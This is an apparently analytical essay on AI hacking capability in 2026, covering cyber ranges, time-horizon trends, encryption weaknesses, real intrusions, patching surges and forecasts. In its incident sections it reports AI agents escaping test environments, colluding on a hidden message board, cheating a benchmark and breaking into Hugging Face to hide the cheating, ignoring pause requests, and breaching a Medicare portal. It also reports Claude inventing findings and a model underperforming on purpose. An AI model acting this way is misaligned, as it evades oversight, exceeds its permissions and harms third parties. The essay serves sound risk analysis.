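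*AgentCyberRange* (2026) compared six AI systems in June and concluded that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". *RangeFactory* (2026) used 1,148 test networks based on 287 chains of attack, so its results depend less on the quirks of one network. The agents in that study were much better at breaking into a first machine than at using it to reach others deeper in the network. Both conclusions were reasonable in the summer, but by December the *AgentCyberRange* conclusion no longer held for stronger models, at least on one difficult network.

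### A network with no planted way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest range so far, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike with The Last Ones, its builders did not plant a route through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped to review the design. The attacker has to gain administrative control of the research department's computers, and AISI's staff gave the models only that objective.

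According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test range is at least 74%.

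GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, though AISI's staff think it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. It had been one of the best models on The Last Ones in July. Scores on Zero Energy jumped from zero to 100% between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, about two months after Sol. A pass-or-fail score does not measure partial progress, so defenders who rely on one may get almost no warning.

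Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI's staff had not seen in earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news coverage compared these two figures, but Thesis9 points out that one is the time taken to build a test and the other is the time taken to pass it.

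A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, so AISI regards them as having started with a foothold inside the company. Zorz adds that some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked recent patches. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a well-built network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could get into one from outside.

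AISI's staff think the result supports OpenAI's view that Astra is a Critical cyber risk. The NCSC responded by telling all organisations that the risks they face have changed (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

### What a time horizon measures

A model's score on one range is hard to compare with its score on another. Time horizons avoid this problem by putting every task on one scale, the time that an expert needs. The curve that researchers fit to a model's results can have this form:

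chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is two hours and k is 1. The model then has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour one, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon is 73 seconds. An attacker with a single chance should care about the 99% horizon, though the 50% horizon may matter most to one who can retry without limit.

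AISI's main figures use the 80% threshold. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months in November 2025. Leaving any one model out of the calculation gave a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model's result explains the drop.

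Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, got similar results in its own tests, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, or about eight and a half doublings in seven years.

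| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | Up to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

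All the estimates show that the horizon has grown quickly, and those that start in 2024 show the fastest growth. The estimates are less reliable as measures of a model's best performance. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months, and an attacker could get it the same day by paying for more tokens.

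The tests have also become too easy. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Estimating the task length at which a model starts to fail requires some failures, so the estimates for the newest models have very wide margins of error. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models of September 2025, a 4.7-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about 40 minutes by the following April. Mythos Preview was evidently far ahead of that, but the suite is too easy to measure by how much.

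### Why the curve does not reach superintelligence

Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove it, such as more computing power and better training, will keep growing at the same rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nearly 13 doublings from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. AI would reach a one-year horizon in the autumn of 2030 if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, or in the spring of 2034 if it doubled every eight months. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in a single winter, and its staff say the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

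Extending these results to longer tasks also assumes that long tasks require the same skills as short ones. A year-long attack on a bank would involve waiting, changing plans and dealing with unpredictable people, and the model might fail at something that never comes up in a 12-hour task. Nobody has timed experts on a set of tasks like that.

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, so they cannot measure tasks that no human can do. Even a one-year horizon would therefore not amount to superhuman hacking. An AI that reliably did a year of an expert's work would be much faster and cheaper than the expert, but might never think of anything the expert would have missed. Conversely, an AI with a modest horizon could be superhuman at a few kinds of attack, and those might be enough to do enormous damage.

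Rapid growth in time horizons on well-defined hacking tasks is not enough to show that AI will become generally superintelligent, because it could improve much more slowly at persuasion, politics or running a company.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Combining many tests is one way to compare models for which some tests have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of cyber ability. Such an index gives each model an ability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, fitted to match the actual scores as closely as possible. Models can then be compared even if they took different tests.

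Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. It is fairly certain that both were ahead of the trend, but the size of each lead is much less certain.

The index also helped explain why GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests, which led some people to conclude that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch's analysts found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. On other tests, both models were already close to the highest possible score, which can be well below 100%. In the ExploitGym benchmark, for example, models must exploit 898 known flaws in a particular way, but its makers estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of them, so Epoch's analysts treated 65% as the maximum.

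Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch's analysts think Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in that skill. They are less sure that it was a big advance in finding flaws, because every public benchmark for finding them in source code had become too easy. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them too.

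Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those. Epoch's analysts conclude that AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left. A less carefully checked program, such as an old hospital records system, would be a better test.

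An AI that improved only at exploitation would mainly help attackers, but also help defenders a little. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch's analysts think this is why several users of Mythos Preview had few false alarms. For a software company with two programmers, not having to investigate 50 false alarms might matter more than finding five extra real flaws.

### Weaknesses in encryption

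In 2026, AI also began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. A flaw in one program affects its users and can be patched, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that relies on the encryption and can be fully fixed only by changing the encryption.

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes can read the owner's messages or forge their signature. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys after only weeks of research. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk.

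Keys of that length were already out of date. NIST stopped allowing US agencies to sign with them after 2013, and most websites now use keys at least twice as long. The danger is mostly to legacy systems, such as a hospital scanner that uses an old key to check that updates are genuine and cannot switch to a longer one.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found potentially much broader weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST's new quantum-resistant standards use different mathematics and are not affected.

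The companies did not name the vulnerable methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that US agencies described the danger in two different ways on December 2. In its own notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if, for example, an attack is possible but so expensive that only a government would pay for it, and only to read another government's secrets.

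Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. Still, the companies had planned to finish their own move to quantum-resistant encryption several years from now, and they now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027. This cuts Mosca's y, the time the move takes, to about six months. A hospital that needs eight years cannot move that fast. Its plans probably assumed that z was the date a quantum computer arrives, but for the affected methods, z may now be the date somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

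These results differ from a high benchmark score because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Cryptographers have tried to break RSA since the 1970s. The findings are therefore some of the best evidence that AI can discover things human experts have missed, which time horizons cannot measure. However, they cover one specialised field, and experts guided DeepMind's work.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published the same week, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that laboratories should disclose such discoveries carefully but not slow the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. In the race model, a pause by careful laboratories would lower d, the rate at which defenders find flaws, without changing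 a, the attackers' rate.

Goldwasser's argument is more convincing if others are likely to find the same weaknesses. Two companies made their discoveries separately within a few months, which would strongly support her argument if they found the same weaknesses, but their statement doesn't make clear whether they did. The benefits of the research also have to outweigh its risks, since a spy could steal an unpublished method, and a model that can find one weakness may be able to find more. Early discovery helps people who can change their encryption in time, but the owner of a scanner that nobody can update gains nothing from it and is harmed if the method leaks.

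### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but, like The Last Ones, no security team to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. A model could try something that set off alarms, fail, and try something else. A real attacker who did that might lose weeks of work, and a criminal might go to prison.

The speed of an attack would matter more if someone were watching. If a security team took 24 hours on average to notice an intruder, and was equally likely to do so at any moment, an attack lasting t hours would have a probability of e^(−t/24) of finishing unnoticed. That is 17% for GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours and 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours. So although both models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, the newer one would be about three times as likely to finish before this team noticed. These numbers are only illustrative, since a model that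 knew about the team might work more quietly and take longer.

Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, has tested attackers against an automatic defender that changed the network's settings during the attack. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-style networks. The company promotes this kind of defence, and its attackers may have been weaker than Astra. Even so, the wide spread in success rates suggests that the design of the network matters a great deal. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges, and results from those would be much better evidence about collapse than another perfect score on an undefended range.

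### What the testers did not think of

Zero Energy is also simpler than most real networks. It has no cloud services, forgotten old machines or employees. Thesis9 notes that a simpler network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. A hospital with a 15-year-old scanner and 1,000 employees who read email might well be easier to break into than Zero Energy, so a model's failure on a well-designed range would not mean that the hospital is safe.

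Scores can also understate what a model can do. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser might improve them. Models may also hold back on purpose, which GPT-6 Astra could do when researchers pushed it to.

A test with a planted route can show only whether a model finds what the test's designers already know about. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* makes this criticism of benchmarks with known solutions, but it also describes two problems with having a model search for flaws in real software outside a controlled test. The result depends partly on luck, and once researchers report a flaw, they cannot fairly use it to test the next model. Irregular's compromise is to bring real software and hardware into a controlled test, with a clear objective and no planted flaws.

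The scores on that test suggest that people are not very good at judging what AI will find difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, Elite, but the other labels were a poor guide to how often the models failed. Time horizons have a similar weakness because they assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

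Superhuman hacking would be harder still to test. Testers would need targets that no human expert can break, and they often would not know whether those targets could be broken. A successful attack would demonstrate superhuman ability, but if the model failed, testers could not tell whether it was too weak or the target was secure, unless someone had proved that no attack was possible.

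## What real attacks and real defence efforts show

Outside controlled tests, AI has carried out much of the work in several well-documented attacks on organisations since September 2025, and defenders have used it to find and fix thousands of flaws.

### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 of them, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning the victims. It did not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long detection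 took.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. If each two hours of AI work needs ten minutes of review, one person could run a dozen such attacks at once.

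The attackers needed few new techniques. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and their own software mainly connected these tools to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic named no victims and gave no figure for the damage, but it found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

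A lone attacker did more visible damage in Mexico. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the attacker reportedly using AI against nine government organisations in early 2026. In under two months, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers and copied hundreds of millions of records on citizens. (Mexico has about 130 million people, so many must appear more than once.) AI let one person do what would once have taken a team, though Jiwon Lim notes in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the attacker still directed every stage.

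### Agents that attacked without being told to

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared system. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they sent about 70,000 messages.

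Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could hide the cheating from it. They did not need to hide it, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had got its answer. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

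The intruder first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11, and spread through several internal clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company's staff found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

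Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of AI that sorts real alarms from false ones. Its staff then needed to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. An open-weight model on the company's own computers finished the work in hours instead of days, but few hospitals would have had such a model ready.

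OpenAI was slower to notice, although the agents were its own. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. By then the agents had also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

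An earlier and smaller break-in came to light only afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and left a small test file.

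OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the same assurance when he revealed the Medicare breach in September, but qualified it with "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

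| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | July 11 | June 19 |
| Victim noticed | By July 16 | September 11, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | July 19 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | By July 21 | September 10 |

Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach for 12 weeks. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, in a review of billions of past runs, and another 29 days to report it. OpenAI sent the report to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half. The attack on Hugging Face was probably easier to notice because it involved thousands of actions by hundreds of agents. A single agent that reads a few files and leaves gives defenders much less evidence.

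*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff checked their own models after the July attack and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken out of a test and into another organisation's systems.

In the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, people used AI to attack. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents belong to the other route to harm, in which AI attacks without being told to. These break-ins are still far from Bostrom's scenario of an AI that hides its aims while it prepares to escape human control. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' safeguards, and the agents were trying to do well on a test. But to do that, they deceived a scoring program and seized another company's machines, which nobody had intended.

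### New ability or old neglect

Writing before the summer's incidents, Lim argued that AI was making existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper without creating new ones, so defenders who fixated on AI-made zero-days might be preparing for the wrong attacks. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024, but most of them used familiar methods. The count would also rise if existing attackers took up AI, so it is a poor measure of how much AI adds. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions used no malicious software, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords.

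The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach fit this account well, and the Medicare breach probably does too. The portal let an outsider give the server instructions through a public page without a password, a mistake much like the one in the hospital's upload page. It is unclear how long the flaw had been there, but Australian government systems were generally in poor condition. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) cites a November 2025 count in which only 22% of government bodies reached the third-best of four security ratings or higher.

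The Hugging Face attack took more skill. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the agents combined zero-days (previously unknown flaws) with user credentials that had leaked onto the internet. They exploited two zero-days in Hugging Face's software on July 11 alone. Lim had called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", a description that was out of date within months. But the leaked credentials were an ordinary weakness, and the agents used them on the way to finding the zero-days. If somebody had cancelled the credentials in time, the agents might have failed or needed much longer.

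Lim's practical advice therefore holds up better than the prediction. Since AI can find many small flaws, Lim recommends layers of protection that stop any one flaw from giving an attacker everything. Defenders then have another chance to catch the intruder at each step in a chain of exploits. Layers would have helped against all four attacks, whether the flaws were new or old.

The Medicare breach also bears on the argument that anyone who waits for proof will act too late. Days after Albanese revealed it, the government ordered every department to list its old systems and replace them faster, starting with the most important. "We can't wait for an old system to fail before replacing it," said the acting home affairs minister, Richard Marles. The breach was itself such a failure, but it did little direct harm and sped up work that the government was already planning. If small incidents reliably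 come before large ones, waiting is less dangerous than the argument assumes. But the wider overhaul is not due to finish until 2030, and the next breach could do more harm.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start. It offered the Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, including makers of operating systems and other widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws. More than 40 further organisations got access. Anthropic also offered credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

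Epoch AI's analysts found that the number of known flaws rated high or critical at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 monthly baseline in April and 262% above it in May. They expected the figures to keep growing because a flaw can take time to reach the public records.

Some of the organisations were impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks.

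But the organisations were also searching much harder than before. Under Lohn and Jackson's rule for people who pool their discoveries, about 8.5 times as much searching would produce May's figure even if the tool had not improved. This estimate is rough because nobody has published how much the 21 organisations searched in 2025. Still, an increase of that size is easy to believe, since up to $100 million in credits was available.

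The curl result, one minor flaw and four false alarms, supports the same conclusion. If earlier AI tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, they might have done the same elsewhere with enough funding. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Running an older model on the same programs with the same budget would give much clearer evidence.

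Glasswing's value as a way to protect people depends heavily on whether money or a better model found the flaws. If older models can find most of the same flaws given enough money, attackers could have found them without Mythos Preview, and restricting access to it held them back less than it seemed. The repairs, which help a program's owner either way, would then be the project's main benefit, and they were more urgent than Anthropic's announcement implied.

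In April, IAPS analysts noted that most of the companies they could identify as getting the head start made ordinary office and internet technology. The large makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, did not appear to be among them. Their products run power grids and water treatment plants, where repairs take longest. The analysts also expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, which would limit the head start to about seven months.

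### The "limited window" letter

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026. The next day, it released an open letter with more than 100 other organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face. *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread and sophisticated, which the signatories expected within months. Brockman said the matter was urgent because open-weight models with hacking skills were only a few months behind the best models.

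The signatories asked different things of four groups:

- Every organisation should treat its defences as an emergency that comes before everything except critical operations. It should fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and put other protections around systems it cannot patch.
- Security companies should keep testing defences against the strongest AI and help the operators of essential services to install and check repairs.
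- Governments should pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and get defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities.
- AI companies should provide access to their models, funding and training, and make it possible to trace what AI agents do and who is responsible for them.

The requests are sensible, but the letter is vague about who will meet them. TechInformed pointed out that it sets no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts, and that some signatories used the occasion to promote their own products. A water company reading the letter in August would have learned what to do first, but not whom to ask for money or how much was available. Crellin contrasted the call for public funding with the US government's cuts in 2025, which reduced the staff of its own cybersecurity agency by about a third.

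The AI companies that signed also sell the tools they recommend, and one of them had just let its agents attack another signatory, which is a reason to look for the same warning from people with less to sell. The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had given one in June, writing of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Neither group said how many more attacks it expected, so it will be hard to tell afterwards whether they were right.

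Brockman offered his own website as an example of how quickly AI can improve security. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. But Brockman had advantages that a hospital lacks. He owned the whole site and could approve every change himself, and nobody would have come to harm if it had stopped working.

### How fast repairs reach the machines

A 2024 survey of 150 organisations by the security company TXOne Networks, which IAPS's analysts cite, found that only 15% installed patches at least monthly on the industrial systems that control physical processes. In most sectors, the usual interval was three months or longer. The main obstacles included a shortage of staff or expertise, named by 48%, and concern about stopping operations, named by 47%. Because the sample was small, the true share that patches at least monthly could be anywhere from about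 10% to 22%.

An operator that patches once a quarter installs a new patch, on average, about 45 days after it has been written and tested. Seven months of warning gives that operator only two or three chances to install patches. More staff would help, as would a spare pump that could run while engineers updated the main one. Without either, a model that is better at finding flaws would do little for the operator.

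Hospitals may be even slower, if the estimate that they take 491 days to update their equipment is right. The survey predates Mythos Preview, and Verizon's 43-day median comes from data that end in October 2025, so neither can show whether fixes in 2026 reached hospital scanners or city water pumps any sooner than before.

Attackers seem to exploit newly disclosed flaws much faster than they used to. IAPS's analysts cite data on 3,529 flaws in which the average time from public disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The time has probably fallen, but the latest figure may exaggerate the change. If the averages group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2018 average includes flaws that attackers took years to exploit, while the 2026 average can include only those exploited within weeks, because any slower exploitation had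 not yet happened when the analysts wrote.

Most software flaws are never known to be used in an attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) said that 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026 by mid-November, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them. That is about one in 73. If a hospital could predict which flaws attackers would use, it could ignore nearly all the others. Without such predictions, it can start with the flaws that attackers are already using, but then somebody else has to be the first victim. The proportion could rise, because cheap AI may make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that human attackers would ignore.

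### When repairs cause the damage

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the week from November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide, Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, and the NSA's classified network went down. Some people suspected an AI-driven attack, but government officials said there had been no coordinated attack and that they had no indication the outages were related.

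Hurried patching is the most likely explanation for at least some of the outages. Three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress this explanation. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the failures at the NSA and the banks. But this evidence is second-hand, and a bank would probably rather admit to a hasty repair than to a successful attack. Nobody has published a technical investigation that covers all the outages.

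The number of repairs had grown. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier, and more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the previous November. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, said that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

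The more fixes a company releases, the more likely it is that one of them breaks something important. If each fix independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one breakage in a month is 6% with 60 fixes and 70% with 1,200. Microsoft puts many fixes into a single monthly update that its customers can test as a whole, so the real increase in risk is probably smaller. But the same staff can't test 1,200 changes as carefully as 60.

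Testing a patch before installing it is riskier now that attackers exploit new flaws faster. When attackers needed a month to exploit a new flaw, a hospital could test the patch for a week at almost no risk. If they need 20 hours, the same week of testing leaves the hospital exposed for about six days. The hospital can reduce both the risk of an attack and the risk of a faulty patch by patching a few less important machines first and the rest the next day, but only if it can manage without those first machines for a day.

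Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, expects the number of patches to peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems in their software. Steinhauer compares the patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is a nuisance but better than letting the bridge fall down. The number would decline if old flaws are fixed faster than programmers and AI add new ones, but the 2026 figures come too early in the surge to show whether this is happening.

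The outages also suggest that preparation can cause harm. Patching everything as fast as possible might have prevented some attacks in November, but it seems to have stopped people from reaching their money, and the same kind of failure could be dangerous on a hospital ward. The letter had asked organisations to check their repairs "without disrupting essential services", and avoiding that disruption turned out to be difficult.

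### What is missing from the record

Anthropic caught the espionage group because the group was using Anthropic's service. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it kept records of what its agents did. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such records with any developer, and the victim may never notice. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from a few companies that looked for misuse and published what they found.

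Victims also leave gaps in the record by not reporting attacks. Only 35% of Australian government bodies reported at least half of their incidents to the national cybersecurity agency, according to the November 2025 count. Quiet, skilful attacks are the most likely to be missing, so the shortage of brilliant AI attacks in the record is weak evidence that none have happened. The record could also overstate AI attacks, because an AI company that calls an attack unprecedented is advertising how powerful its product is.

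None of these attackers was close to superintelligence. Claude made up passwords in 2025, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. They caused no disaster, but an attacker that made neither mistake might. The lessons about defenders would still apply, because a superhuman hacker would find the same unread inboxes and quarterly patch schedules that these agents and human attackers found, unless someone changes them first.

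There had been no publicly known AI-driven catastrophe by December 2026. A sceptic can say that AI attacks are ordinary crime made cheaper, so nobody should have expected one. Someone who favours preparation can reply that early patching and restricted access prevented one, or that the most dangerous systems are still in careful hands. Both views are consistent with what happened. Suppose someone finds them equally plausible, and thinks the chance of a year without a catastrophe was 99% if the sceptic is right and 90% if the other side is. Such a year should raise their confidence in the sceptical view only from 50% to 52%.

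Comparing similar organisations would be more informative. If water companies that patched early in 2026 suffered fewer break-ins than those that did not, preparation probably helped, at least against present attackers. Few governments collect the figures this comparison needs, so IAPS's analysts propose a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics to gather them. The bureau could count only the attacks that somebody had noticed, but it could also record how long each organisation took to notice them, which would have been the most useful figure for the Medicare portal.

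## Forecasts, and the objection that the threat is speculative

The water company's $10 million control system was worth buying only if the chance of a superhuman attack was above 6%. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows whether that chance is 60% or zero, and that it is foolish to spend money based on a made-up number.

### What "speculative" means

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection precise. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled whether it was on course to hit. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade would not be speculative in this sense, because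 no measurement is likely to settle whether the war will happen.

By far the most speculative risk on their list is that an advanced AI causes a catastrophe its developers did not intend. They are much more concerned about people using AI to carry out attacks, and they want stronger defences against those attacks. They leave military AI out of the essay, so their argument does not cover the state-run agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

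A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid YR4 did. The uncertainty is mainly a reason to do cheap research before paying for expensive defences, provided there is time. Astronomers had seven years before YR4's possible impact.

### Intelligence and power

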